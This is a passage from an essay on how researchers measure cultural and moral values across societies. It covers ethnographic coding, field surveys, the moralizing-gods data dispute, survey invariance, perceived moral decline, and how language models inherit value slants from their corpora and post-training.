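Curry and colleagues say that they could not measure how strongly people held these values, or what happened when two of them conflicted. In a comment published with the article, the philosopher David Wong gave an example of what this leaves out. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Both men valued family and presumably disapproved of theft, so they would get the same codes in the study, which would not record the question on which they appear to differ.

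Most political disputes about values are of this kind. Lee Kuan Yew and Kim Dae-jung could both have accepted that Koreans and Singaporeans praise loyalty, respect for elders and fairness. They disagreed about how much obedience a government can demand in the name of such values. The study's description is neutral between them mainly because it is too general to cover their disagreement, just as the word "transfer" is too general to distinguish a gift from a bribe. The study also reports that societies seemed to rank the seven differently, with family ahead of the group in some places and behind it in others, but this was an impression from reading the material, not a result.

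The other commentators mostly asked whether the theory left out too much of morality. The economist Herbert Gintis welcomed the findings. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people everywhere also moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, and he asked what would count against the theory. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cited the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they said had caused hunger and had nothing to do with cooperation.

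The reply suggests that sexual morality is cooperation about sex, since infidelity breaks an agreement and taking somebody's partner resembles theft. It also suggests that Hindus may protect the cow because they see her as a mother, which would make the rule a case of family loyalty. This may be right about some Hindus. But if a rule about cows can count as helping kin, it is hard to think of a value that couldn't be fitted into one of the seven categories. The more values the theory can absorb this way, the less we learn from a uniform result. A Hindu who sees the cow as his mother might also object to having his devotion described as a solution to a problem in game theory.

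The archive consists largely of outsiders' descriptions, and half of those in the study appeared before about 1967. Feminist anthropologists were talking about books of this sort when they complained that earlier fieldworkers had reported the elders' values as everyone's. Coding a hundred such books will not correct a mistake that their writers shared. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven values. The researchers therefore treated a missing value as a gap in the records because, as they put it, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

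A 2024 extension used a computer to analyse the archive's 196 other societies, bringing the total to 256. Instead of relying on human coders, it counted words associated with each of the seven values. It again found most of the values in most societies, in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. This makes it less likely that the original result depended on an unusual sample of societies. The counts also matched the earlier hand coding reasonably well. But a word count depends even more on the ethnographer's choice of words than a human coder does, and it uses the same archive, so it can't show whether the people described would have recognised themselves.

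### Asking people what makes someone good

The obvious alternative is to ask the people themselves. In *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues asked more than 600 people at eight field sites to list up to five behaviours that make someone a good person and up to five that make someone a bad one. The sites ranged from the camps of Hadza foragers in Tanzania to a city in southern Siberia. The researchers chose not to use a ready-made questionnaire, partly because many languages have no word for "moral".

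They scored each answer by its place in the list. In a list of five, the first item gets 1, the second 0.8 and the last 0.2, and a person who doesn't mention the item counts as 0. The average over everyone at a site is higher when more people mention something and when they mention it earlier. Leaving aside answers that only repeated the question, such as "has a good heart", these came top:

| Site | A good person | Score | A bad person | Score |
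|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal Tanna, Vanuatu | Is generous | 0.40 | Steals | 0.46 |
| Inland Tanna, Vanuatu | Is hospitable | 0.45 | Steals | 0.37 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Is loving | 0.40 | Murders | 0.34 |
| Lovu, Fiji | Is honest | 0.38 | Steals | 0.36 |
| Yasawa, Fiji | Goes to church | 0.39 | Steals | 0.33 |
| Mauritius | Speaks well | 0.33 | Is violent | 0.30 |
| Marajó, Brazil | Is helpful | 0.18 | Is ignorant or arrogant | 0.14 |
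| Tyva Republic, Russia | Is honest | 0.28 | Is dishonest | 0.35 |

Across all the sites, people most often described a good person as generous, helpful or honest, and a bad person as a thief, a liar or someone violent. This partly supports Curry and colleagues, since respect for property was also the value they found in most societies. But generosity, which came first here among the marks of a good person, is the one they had found too hard to code. Their seven behaviours include neither honesty nor the abuse of drink and drugs, which came fourth among the marks of a bad person. Bravery did not come first at any site. An ethnographer may hear a lot about bravery because people tell her war stories, while a villager asked to name a good person may think of someone who recently shared food.

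The scores also show little agreement within each site. Theft was the most prominent answer overall, yet only 235 of the 650 people who described a bad person mentioned it. On Marajó, the lists had hardly anything in common. Helpfulness was the most prominent answer there, but writing that "the people of Marajó value helpfulness" would mislead a reader who took it for a consensus.

This method still depends on the researcher's judgment. Purzycki sorted all the translated answers into categories, and some answers are hard to translate into English. The Brazilian word *ignorante*, for example, refers on Marajó to someone who ignores other people's opinions and thinks his own are superior. A short list also doesn't show what a person would do if honesty and generosity conflicted. But there is some evidence that the lists are related to behavior. The same people had played a game in which they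 put coins into one of two cups according to the roll of a die, and nobody could see whether they followed the rules. Those who listed honesty or dishonesty were slightly more likely to play fairly, although their beliefs about gods predicted this better.

### When gods began to punish

Several of these researchers also took opposing sides in a dispute about religion. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan had proposed the Big Gods hypothesis, that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped strangers trust one another and so helped small societies become large ones. Harvey Whitehouse, a co-author of the sixty-society study, led a team that tested the idea with Seshat, a databank in which researchers code facts about past societies century by century. The team reported in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (*Nature*, 2019) that such gods came after societies had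 already grown to around a million people. In the blog post *A bad time for (some) theories but a good time for history?*, Whitehouse and Francois called the paper "just a first step" but thought the hypothesis was already one of the first casualties of the new data.

Norenzayan, Purzycki and three others from the eight-site study were among the fifteen researchers who wrote *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021), a critique that examined the team's published computer code. Seshat listed 490 of 801 observations about moralizing gods, or 61 per cent, as unknown or suspected unknown. The code changed all of these to "absent" before the analysis, and the team's paper did not mention the change. Only one of the twelve regions that the team used to test the order of events had a single century in which researchers knew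 that such gods were absent before they appeared.

Suppose, for example, that the people of a region came to believe in the second century that a god punishes cheats, but nobody there could write until the fifth century.

| Century | Population | What people believed | Surviving evidence of belief | Code if unknown becomes "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | No such god | None | Absent |
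| 2 | 6,000 | A god punishes cheats | None | Absent |
| 3 | 9,000 | The same | None | Absent |
| 4 | 900,000 | The same | None | Absent |
| 5 | 1,100,000 | The same | A temple inscription | Present |

Belief in the god began two centuries before the growth, but the coded data put it a century after. If the researchers had left the unknown centuries blank, they could have said only that the belief began by the fifth century. They could not have said whether the belief or the growth came first, because the same evidence would survive if people had invented the god in the fifth century.

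The real regions resemble the invented one. Moralizing gods nearly always first appear in the databank at the same time as writing or after it. In Hawaii they first appear when Europeans arrived and wrote about them, although comparisons with other Polynesian peoples suggest that Hawaiians already believed in spirits who punished wrongdoing. When Beheim and colleagues moved the first appearance back by one century in all twelve regions and reran the team's own test, the result reversed, and the gods came before the fastest growth. Their statistical model, which left out the unknown cases, put the probable origin of the belief about 958 years before the first record. This estimate is shaky too, because the known cases come mostly from large societies with writing, and small societies without it may not have followed the same pattern.

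Patrick Savage, a member of the original team, had replied within days of the critique's release as a preprint. In *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, Savage (2019) pointed out that historians know conquerors or missionaries from large societies brought the recorded gods to six of the twelve regions. Moving the date back a century would put Buddhism in Japan before anyone had brought it there. He calculated that researchers would have to be wrong by at least 500 years for the order to reverse in half of the other six regions.

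This is a reasonable objection, but it assumes that the conquered or converted peoples had no punishing gods of their own, and for most of them nobody knows whether they did. The conquests also caused a problem with the population figures, because the databank gave a conquered region the population of its empire. Three regions therefore went from a few thousand people to around twenty million within a century, just before the first recorded gods. Beheim and colleagues repeated the test on the other six regions alone and found no clear difference between growth before and after the gods, whether they used the recorded dates or moved them back a century. Moving the dates back 300 years again put the gods first. Savage probably needed a larger shift because he had counted regions one at a time, whereas Beheim and colleagues pooled them.

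The critics' own claim had become more modest by then. The title of their 2019 preprint stated that moralizing gods precede complex societies. In the accepted manuscript, *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (2021), they still wrote that the results from the six regions were compatible with those from all twelve. In the *Nature* version, they reported the weaker findings for those six regions and concluded that the threshold of a million people was an artefact of the coding.

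The authors retracted the original paper in July 2021, although three of them dissented. They kept its conclusion. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022) reports a new analysis that corrects the treatment of missing data, expands the databank and uses a more direct test of causes. It again finds that the largest increases in complexity came before the gods, and that the gods did not contribute to them. *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), a response to commentators, attributes both the gods and the complexity mainly to warfare and productive farming.

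The argument is now largely about the code "inferred absent", which the team uses when it judges from other evidence that a people had no such belief. Purzycki and others objected that the historical record did not support these inferences. Turchin and colleagues answered that their critics had apparently not looked at the 210 pages of narratives and 219 pages of tables that justify them. They also rejected the critics' simulation, which was meant to show that the new method cannot detect causes. In *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward*, Larson, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) were still answering critics of the 2019 paper. Giving a reason for each inference is a great improvement on leaving the codes unexplained, because a specialist in a region can then say what is wrong with the reasoning. But until enough specialists have checked these inferences, outsiders should probably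 regard it as unsettled whether moralizing gods came before or after societies grew.

### Politics or a correctable error

Researchers on both sides of the gods dispute had a stake in the outcome. Norenzayan was defending his own hypothesis, Whitehouse's team was defending a new databank, and six of the critics declared that they worked on a rival one. A reader might reasonably suspect each side of being less curious about its own mistakes. But the rivalry was professional rather than political. The Big Gods hypothesis might appeal to someone who thinks society would collapse without religion, and its refutation to a secularist, but the critics found the problem in the code without needing to know anyone's religion.

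The definition of a moralizing god is a better place to look for values. Besides creator gods who supported morality in general, the 2019 paper counted only supernatural punishment for unfairness, failures of reciprocity and disloyalty to the group. A spirit who punished only murder or theft might therefore not have counted, even though the databank had separate codes for such cases. The critics noted that the earliest divine concern they could find in Mesopotamia was with murder. The team's choice seems to have come more from a theory about cooperation than from politics, but it involved a judgement about which parts of morality matter most. It could also change the date at which a people's gods counted as moral. This somewhat supports the evaluation claim. It also shows that a value judgement in a codebook can be open to criticism, since anyone who prefers a wider definition can recode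 the data and see what changes.

*Nature* took 21 months to accept the critique, from May 2019 to February 2021, and in the meantime anyone could cite the original result. The critique succeeded because the team had published its data and code, and because the databank's coders had written "unknown" where they did not know. Ordinary ethnographies rarely include comparable records. Redfield's readers could not tell whether he had asked the villagers about their quarrels and heard of none, or had not asked. Mead's field notes let Orans answer such questions seventy years later, but few readers of an ethnography see the field notes, and many anthropologists have left none.

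## Whether surveys measure the same values everywhere

The people at the eight field sites described good and bad behaviour in their own words, and Purzycki sorted the answers afterwards. In large surveys, researchers usually set the categories first, giving everyone the same questions and the same answers to choose from. This lets them survey thousands of people in dozens of countries. The people who write the questions still influence what readers learn about the respondents, though less visibly than a narrator would. Comparisons between countries are also only fair if people in each country interpret the questions and answer choices in the same way.

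### Two questionnaires and a map

Two approaches to values dominate the social sciences, as Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz (2012) point out in *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research*. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed one, and the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed the other.

In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) starts from what he thinks all people must do to survive, which is meet their bodily needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups going. From these needs he derives ten values, such as security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. The version of his questionnaire in the European Social Survey has 21 short portraits of people, with lines such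 as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism. Respondents say how similar each person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", so they don't need a view about hedonism in the abstract.

Schwartz admits that a researcher can divide his circle of values "arbitrarily into as many or as few value categories as is useful". The division affects what a survey can show. His original ten values did not include "face", which he defines as security and power through keeping up one's public image and avoiding humiliation. He made it a separate category only when later research led him to divide the circle into nineteen values. A survey of duellists using the original ten would probably have recorded their concern for honour as a mixture of other values.

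The answers can still count against the list. Schwartz checked whether people's answers kept the ten values apart. They did in 79 per cent of the 71 samples that used the 21 portraits, but in only 30 per cent of the 49 samples that used his older questionnaire, which asked people to rate abstract words such as "equality". He adds that the values usually separate better in large samples and in more developed countries. The samples for the 21 portraits were larger and came from relatively developed countries, which may explain part of the gap. But answers to his newest questionnaire, which has 57 portraits, kept the values apart in 80 per cent of 90 samples, even though most of those samples were small and they came from developing as well as developed countries. So the list has passed a real test, although the result depends a good deal on which questionnaire people answer.

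The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has given a common questionnaire to people in almost 100 countries. Its topics include religion, the roles of men and women, work, democracy and tolerance. Inglehart and Welzel used ten of the questions, on subjects such as God, national pride, abortion and homosexuality, to draw a well-known map of the world's cultures. A statistical procedure finds which answers tend to go together and combines them into two scales, one from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values and the other from "survival" to "self-expression" values. Each country's position on the map is its average on the two scales. Inglehart and Welzel draw borders around groups of countries and give them labels such as "Confucian" and "Protestant Europe".

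Most of what people told the interviewers doesn't appear on this map. The survey contains several hundred variables, and *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to choosing among them for a model, recommends concentrating on the two scales so that the model doesn't become too detailed. That is a sensible reason to leave variables out, but the names of the scales are harder to defend as neutral. A devout woman who answers honestly will be placed at the opposite end from "rational", and she could reasonably object that the questions didn't test her reasoning. Renaming the scale "religious to secular" would remove much of the insult without changing any answers.

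### When the same answer means different things

The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of subject. *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports that 34 per cent of Americans said in a 2023–24 poll that most people can be trusted. *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (Pew Research Center, 2025) gives a figure of 55 per cent for February 2025. Pew ran both surveys, but the first offered the alternative that "you can't be too careful" in dealing with people, and the second offered the blunter one that most people can't be trusted. The surveys also differed in other ways, but it is hard to believe that a fifth of the country became trusting within about a year. *Rethinking the Classic Social Trust Question Wording* (Brown and Horowitz, 2019), by two Pew researchers, had already suggested that the older question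 may measure caution as well as trust.

A translator could easily make a change like this by accident. Schwartz tries to prevent it by having a second person translate each version back into English, usually with about three rounds of corrections. But even a perfect translation can't remove differences in manners, such as how willing people are to praise themselves.

Researchers look for such problems by testing for measurement invariance, which means that a question works alike in two groups. They usually assume that each person's answer has this form:

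answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The value term is how strongly the person holds the value, which nobody can observe directly. The loading is how much the answer rises when the value term rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose value term is zero, so it includes anything that raises or lowers a whole group's answers. The error is everything else, and it averages to zero over many people.

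Suppose that people in two countries care equally about helping others, with an average of 3 on the hidden scale. The question has a loading of 0.8 in both. In the first country it is boastful to call oneself helpful, so the intercept is 1. In the second nobody minds, and the intercept is 2. The average answers are then:

- First country: 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4
- Second country: 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4

The second country appears to value helpfulness one point more on a scale from 0 to 6, although the two countries value it equally.

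Researchers can't detect this from one question, because a higher intercept and a stronger value produce the same answers, so they ask several questions about each value. If two other questions about helping work identically in both countries and average 3.4 in each, something is probably wrong with the question that averages 4.4. The formal test has three levels. At each level, researchers force more of the model to be equal across countries and check whether the model fits the answers much worse.

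| Level | What must be the same | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which value | Whether the answers have the same general structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the value is related to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | How strongly each country holds the value on average |

A set of questions can pass all three levels and still give misleading results. If modesty lowers one country's answers to all three questions about helping by one point, the answers will still be consistent with one another, but people there will seem to care less about helping. Researchers who use Schwartz's portraits often subtract each person's average answer across all the values from their score on each value, to compare priorities instead of raw scores. This corrects for people who give low answers to everything, but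 not for people who are modest about their kindness and frank about their ambition.

### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Comparing countries' averages on the cultural map requires the third level. In an article first published in 2015, the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the survey's main value scales and concluded that they were not comparable across countries. Rudnev (2016), a values researcher, writes in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that he had tried something similar with the self-expression scale, but his models never reached a solution because the countries differed too much.

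Welzel and Inglehart replied that such tests were the wrong way to judge the scales. In a response that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complained that his opponents cared only about "internal coherence", meaning how well the questions fit together. He thought researchers should judge a scale by its "external linkages", meaning whether it is related to the things it should be. If countries that score high on self-expression also tend to have effective democracies, as his theory predicts, he argued that the scale must be measuring something real.

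The correlation that Welzel offers as evidence is a good reason to think that the scale isn't just noise, but it does little to show that the questions work alike everywhere. People in democracies may be more willing to tell a stranger that they accept homosexuality. If so, the intercepts would differ between democracies and dictatorships, and this difference would strengthen the correlation.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) made a stronger argument in *Non-invariance?* that, because surveys offer a limited range of answers, large differences between countries' averages can by themselves change how strongly the questions correlate. For example, if half the people in one country accept divorce and the same half accept abortion, the two answers are perfectly correlated. If 95 per cent of people in another country accept divorce and half accept abortion, the correlation can't be higher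 than about 0.23, even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, because so few people reject divorce. The questions might then fail a test of equivalence even though everyone understood them in the same way.

So failing the test doesn't prove that people misunderstood the questions. They may still have understood them differently, though. Statisticians also have models for answers that pile up at one end of a scale.

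The two sides also disagree about what a value scale is. In the model above, a value causes the answers, much as an infection causes a fever and a cough, so the answers should be correlated. According to Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Welzel's team treats a value scale more like an index, which researchers define by adding up parts that need not be correlated. For example, a researcher can combine income and education into a measure of social status without claiming that status causes both. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical justification for this view and ignores how hard it is to check whether such an index is valid.

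The case for the scales' neutrality is weaker if they are indexes. A researcher who says that a hidden value causes the answers makes a claim that the data can contradict. If she instead defines "self-expression" as the sum of certain answers, the data can't show that she chose the wrong ones, and readers have to ask why she included tolerance of homosexuality but not, for example, the freedom to wear religious dress.

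In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel's team again argued that the failures are artefacts of differences between averages, and claimed to have shown this with a mathematical proof and an example. In 2024 the psychologists David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner also questioned the premises of invariance testing. The dispute is still open, but it matters much more for some comparisons than others. In Pew's 2025 survey, 83 per cent of Swedes and 14 per cent of Turks said that most people can be trusted. Differences in wording or manners would have to be enormous to explain that gap. The same survey found 55 per cent in the United States and 53 per cent in Indonesia, and a small difference in how people understood the question could easily reverse that order.

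### The belief that people used to be better

Repeating a survey in one country avoids most problems of translation. It also lets researchers check what ordinary people say about morality in the past, by comparing people's memories of an earlier decade with the answers people gave at the time.

*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) draws on 177 questions that pollsters asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people's morality had changed. The polls covered 220,772 people, and on 84 per cent of the questions a majority said that morality had got worse. Another 58 questions, from surveys of 354,120 people in 59 other countries between 1996 and 2007, gave nearly the same result.

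Mastroianni and Gilbert then asked Americans directly how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.91 for people in 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020. In a later study, 387 participants also rated people who lived before they were born. Their average rating was 5.05 for people forty years before the participant's birth, 5.14 for twenty years before and 5.13 for the birth year. It then fell to 4.96 for the year the participant turned twenty and 4.27 for 2021. Transparent Replications (2024) repeated this study with 533 people and found the same pattern.

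People of very different ages therefore agreed that a decline had happened, but each placed its beginning near their own birth, so they can't all be right about the date. Conservatives saw more decline than liberals did, but liberals saw it too. People also made exceptions. For example, 59 per cent said that the treatment of African Americans had improved.

To find out whether people's view of their own time had really become worse, Mastroianni and Gilbert collected 107 questions about current behaviour that pollsters had asked at least twice, at least ten years apart, between 1965 and 2020. One was whether people had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue during the past year. Over four million Americans had answered, and on average the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in their answers. Surveys from other countries gave similar results. Mastroianni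 and Gilbert concluded that the decline was an illusion, and suggested that people hear mostly bad news about strangers today while their bad memories of the past fade. Consistent with this, people who judged that individuals in general had become worse since 2005 thought that those they knew personally had become better. Better evidence about the past should weaken such an illusion, and one experiment has tried this with a language model trained on text up to 1930.

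### Has morality really stayed the same?

Mastroianni and Gilbert also claimed that Americans had reported moral decline at the same rate for seventy years. The blogger behind Just the Social Facts, who works with survey data, points out in *Bad to worse?* (2026) that their 177 results come from more than 70 different questions, including one about helping neighbours and another about crime. If pollsters changed the questions over the years, combining the results could hide a real trend. On one often-repeated question, he found that satisfaction with the country's morals and ethics had clearly fallen, but another repeated question showed no clear trend. This is a good objection to the claim that the belief has been constant, although it doesn't show that morals have declined.

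Scott Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, noting that most of the questions about current behaviour cover only about 2000 to 2015, a short time to notice a slow decline. He also suspects that "variance explained" makes large changes look small, and simple arithmetic supports him. Silver and colleagues report that the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018. If it fell steadily, the year of the survey would explain only about half of one per cent of the variation in answers, because Americans disagreed so much in every year. Most readers would still consider a fall of twelve percentage points important.

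A fall in trust may not reflect a fall in trustworthiness, since people may have become more suspicious of neighbours who behave as well as ever. Mastroianni and Gilbert also cite research finding that cooperation in a standard laboratory game rose between 1956 and 2017. The evidence seems to show that everyday kindness has not collapsed, but it is too weak to show that nothing has changed.

Alexander's most important objection is about what counts as morality. Mastroianni and Gilbert deliberately left out subjects whose moral importance had changed over time or differed between groups, such as going to church. Among the questions they used to measure current morality, he could find none about sex, marriage, drugs, patriotism or religion. An American born in 1940 might have learned that morality was mostly about these subjects. By that standard morality has declined a great deal, and she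 could notice this without misremembering the past. Alexander suggests that each generation judges the present by the standards it grew up with, which would explain why people think the decline began around when they were born.

His explanation is incomplete, because people also saw a decline when asked about kindness and honesty. Respondents rated people forty years before their own birth slightly lower than people twenty years before it, which he takes as some support. But that difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the two ratings were practically equal in the replication.

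Mastroianni and Gilbert avoided taking sides about church or sex by keeping to behaviour that nearly all Americans approve of, but this affects what their study can claim, because it leaves out the subjects on which people who complain of moral decline may have the best evidence. Alexander reports, for instance, that church membership fell from about 75 to 50 per cent of Americans between 1940 and 2020. A churchgoer and an atheist could both accept that figure and agree that people let strangers go ahead of them about as often as they did ten years earlier. They would still disagree about whether the two facts together amount to a decline.

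## What language models take from existing accounts of values

While pollsters write their own questions about morality, developers of language models mostly start from text that people wrote for other purposes, such as histories, laws, sermons, novels and arguments on the internet. The model can describe almost any group's values within seconds, but its description depends on what those writers chose to record and how they presented it.

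### Ninety accounts and ten

Developers first train a model to predict text. For each position in a passage, the model gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The developers then adjust the model to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(word t | words 1 to t − 1)

The sum runs over all N words in the corpus, and p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The lower this probability, the more the word adds to the loss, regardless of whether the text is true or fair.

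Suppose a corpus contains 100 accounts of a country's last duel, identical except for their final sentence. Ninety conclude that law had defeated violence (lesson A), and ten that gentlemen had stopped caring about honour (lesson B). If a model gives lesson A a probability of q and lesson B a probability of 1 − q, its average loss on the final sentence is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), which is 0.69 if q is 0.5, 0.33 if q is 0.9, and 0.47 if q is 0.99. The loss is lowest when q is 0.9, so training pushes the model towards the proportions in its corpus.

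The output also depends on how a program uses these probabilities. If it samples at the learned rates, it prints lesson A about 90 per cent of the time. If it always takes the most likely continuation, it prints A every time and never B, even though the model has learned both. A setting called temperature allows rates between these two. At a temperature of 0.3, and assuming a single word decides between the lessons, B would appear less than once in a thousand attempts.

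Naming a narrator in the prompt can make the model produce lesson B again. Suppose retired officers wrote 12 of the 100 accounts, and nine of them draw lesson B. A prompt that begins "A retired officer recalls" should then produce B about 75 per cent of the time. This works because officers draw lesson B more often than the other authors do, and the corpus shows which authors were officers. Naming a narrator helps little if people of that kind wrote nothing. A model prompted to answer as a slave in Saint-Domingue in 1790 must build the answer from what other people wrote about slaves, including colonists like La Barre.

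The example is simpler than real training in two ways. First, models also generalise from similar passages, so they match the proportions only roughly. Second, the number of accounts that give a lesson can differ from the number of people who believe it. If eighty newspapers copied one article, lesson A may have far fewer believers than its share of the corpus suggests.

### Corpus and post-training

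A model first inherits the selection of texts in its corpus. OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020, was trained on a corpus that was about 93 per cent English. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, calculate that the corpus contained 181 billion English words and 190 million Chinese ones, although Chinese has more than twice as many native speakers as English.

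Wording has a separate effect, which partly depends on the user. If she asks about an official who took a bribe, the most similar passages in the corpus probably come from prosecutors and reformers. If she calls the same payment a gift, they probably come from other people. The model may then repeat her own judgement in more detail. In the duelling example, the 100 authors agreed on every event and disagreed only about what the ending meant, which shows how a model could take on their shared plot.

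Post-training, the further training that turns a model of text into an assistant, brings in other people's values. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) explains that developers may train a model on sample answers, have paid raters compare pairs of answers, or write a short list of principles for another model to apply. If raters prefer answers that mention both lessons of the last duel, the model will learn to give both, though perhaps none of the 100 authors did. Johnson and colleagues report that 77 per cent of the raters for one early OpenAI project of this kind were white and 74 per cent were American citizens. A slant in a chatbot's answer could therefore come from the corpus, the raters or the company, and readers can't tell which from the answer alone.

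### GPT-3 as a summariser

Johnson and colleagues tested GPT-3 between June and October 2021, before OpenAI had added most of this further training. They posted a preprint in March 2022, re-examined their raw data in 2025 and published the article in 2026. The original model no longer exists, so nobody can repeat the tests exactly.

The team had ties to ten countries and spoke six languages. They chose laws, speeches and philosophical works that expressed clear values, often ones they expected to conflict with mainstream American values. They asked GPT-3 for a short summary of each text or one suitable for a seven-year-old. They usually did this six times for an English text and more often for texts in other languages. Then they read the results together and decided whether the values had changed.

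| Text | Runs | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of Australia's 1996 gun controls | 6 | 4 kept the values, 1 blamed the Greens, 1 reversed the values |
| Simone de Beauvoir on men's ideal woman | 9 | 3 kept the values, 6 changed them |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | 20 | 6 kept the values, 10 changed them, 5 made little sense |
| A French government text on secularism | 12 | 1 kept the original framing |
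| A United Nations convention on women's rights | 8 | 7 kept the values |

(The published counts for Merkel add up to 21.)

The reversed summary of the gun law is the most striking result. The original passage calls owning a gun a privilege that depends on public safety. The summary says that the government "wants to ban" certain rifles and shotguns, calls this the first step towards confiscating all firearms, and tells readers to contact their representatives. This is a clear example of what White describes, a plot added to a document that had none. The summary introduces facts that were not in the passage, describes them in an opponent's words, and supplies an ending that has not happened.

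The team describes the general pattern as an American accent. This may be right about guns, but the accent is closer to one party's than to the whole country's. The article cites a 2019 poll in which 47 per cent of Americans thought protecting gun rights mattered more than controlling guns. The figure was 81 per cent among Republicans and 21 per cent among Democrats.

The evidence of American influence is weaker for Merkel's speech. One summary added that "we must decide who comes", which the team reads as an echo of American debates. But John Howard, the Australian prime minister, campaigned in 2001 on almost the same words, and many of Merkel's German opponents said similar things. GPT-3 wrote that summary in German, so it could have been reproducing German arguments. To show that the changes were specifically American, the team would also have needed to test whether GPT-3 preserved mainstream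 American values when it summarized texts expressing them. The one American text they describe is a speech by the black radical Malcolm X, whose values GPT-3 did not preserve either, and they judged the results too toxic to publish.

The tests also depended on the team's reading of the summaries. The team concluded that texts negotiated by many countries keep their values better when summarized, perhaps because no single culture dominates the wording. The seven summaries of the women's convention that the team judged faithful apparently include "The right to an abortion is a human right". The passage they had entered gives men and women equal rights to decide how many children to have, and doesn't mention abortion. Several governments that ratified the convention have banned abortion in nearly all cases and would call this summary a distortion. The team also counted a UNESCO text on the environmental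 duties of AI developers as stable, although one summary excerpt describes AI as "a powerful tool for tackling climate change". A coder who didn't know what the researchers expected, like the one in the sixty-society study, might have judged these cases differently.

The study shows that a model's summary can take a different side from the original text. It is too small to show how often GPT-3 did this, and it does not compare GPT-3 with human summarisers, who presumably also change a text's values.

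### Fourteen novels in fourteen languages

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared models with people. They took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, and used software to translate every summary into all 14 languages. Three people who knew the language and lived in a matching region wrote a moral for each of the 196 resulting texts, giving 588 human morals. The researchers then told several models to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in the relevant country and to write a moral for the same text.

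To compare the morals, they used programs that turn sentences into lists of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Two lists that match perfectly score 1. These are the averages for the two strongest models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, both of which their makers have since replaced:

| Two morals for the same story | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two people, same language | 0.43 |
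| A person and GPT-4o, same language | 0.47 |
| A person and Gemini, same language | 0.47 |
| Two people, different languages | 0.42 |
| Gemini in two languages | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o in two languages | 0.68 |

The models' morals were closer to people's morals than people's morals were to one another. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because one would expect it of answers near the middle of a scattered group. If three people stand at 0, 5 and 10 metres along a wall, they are on average 6.7 metres apart, but someone else standing at 5 metres is on average only 3.3 metres from them. Wu and Piper suggest much the same explanation.

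The drawback, shown in the last two rows, is that GPT-4o's morals varied much less between languages than human morals varied between people. For a Dutch detective novel, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in 12 of its 14 morals. The human morals for the same book included a Czech reader's "Even an old hand can make a mistake" and a French reader's remark that not every truth is good to reveal.

In the human rows, two people who shared a language were only about 0.01 more alike than two who didn't. This suggests that most of the variety the models lacked was between individuals rather than between cultures, which may also explain why naming a nationality in the prompt restored so little of it. In the duelling example, naming an officer helped because officers favoured lesson B, whereas nationality was of very little use in predicting which moral these readers would choose.

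The instructions probably made the models look narrower than they are. Wu and Piper told the models to reflect values "widely accepted in your culture", but asked people only for the story's central lesson. Each pair of human morals also came from two people, while each pair of model morals came from one model. A stricter comparison would ask one multilingual person to write all 14 morals, though few people could do this.

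In a second survey, readers in all 14 languages chose between pairs of morals for five of the stories. They strongly preferred morals written for the story they were judging, and slightly preferred those by people from their own region and language. They also consistently preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones. If raters in post-training have similar tastes, they will reward common morals and make unusual ones even rarer.

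Wu and Piper also had two models label the values in each moral, using Schwartz's list of ten. Morals from GPT-4o and Gemini expressed common values such as security and benevolence more often than people's morals did, and rarer ones such as power, achievement and hedonism less often. This evidence is weaker because models did the labelling, but the two labellers agreed on 85 per cent of their decisions.

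### Models from different countries

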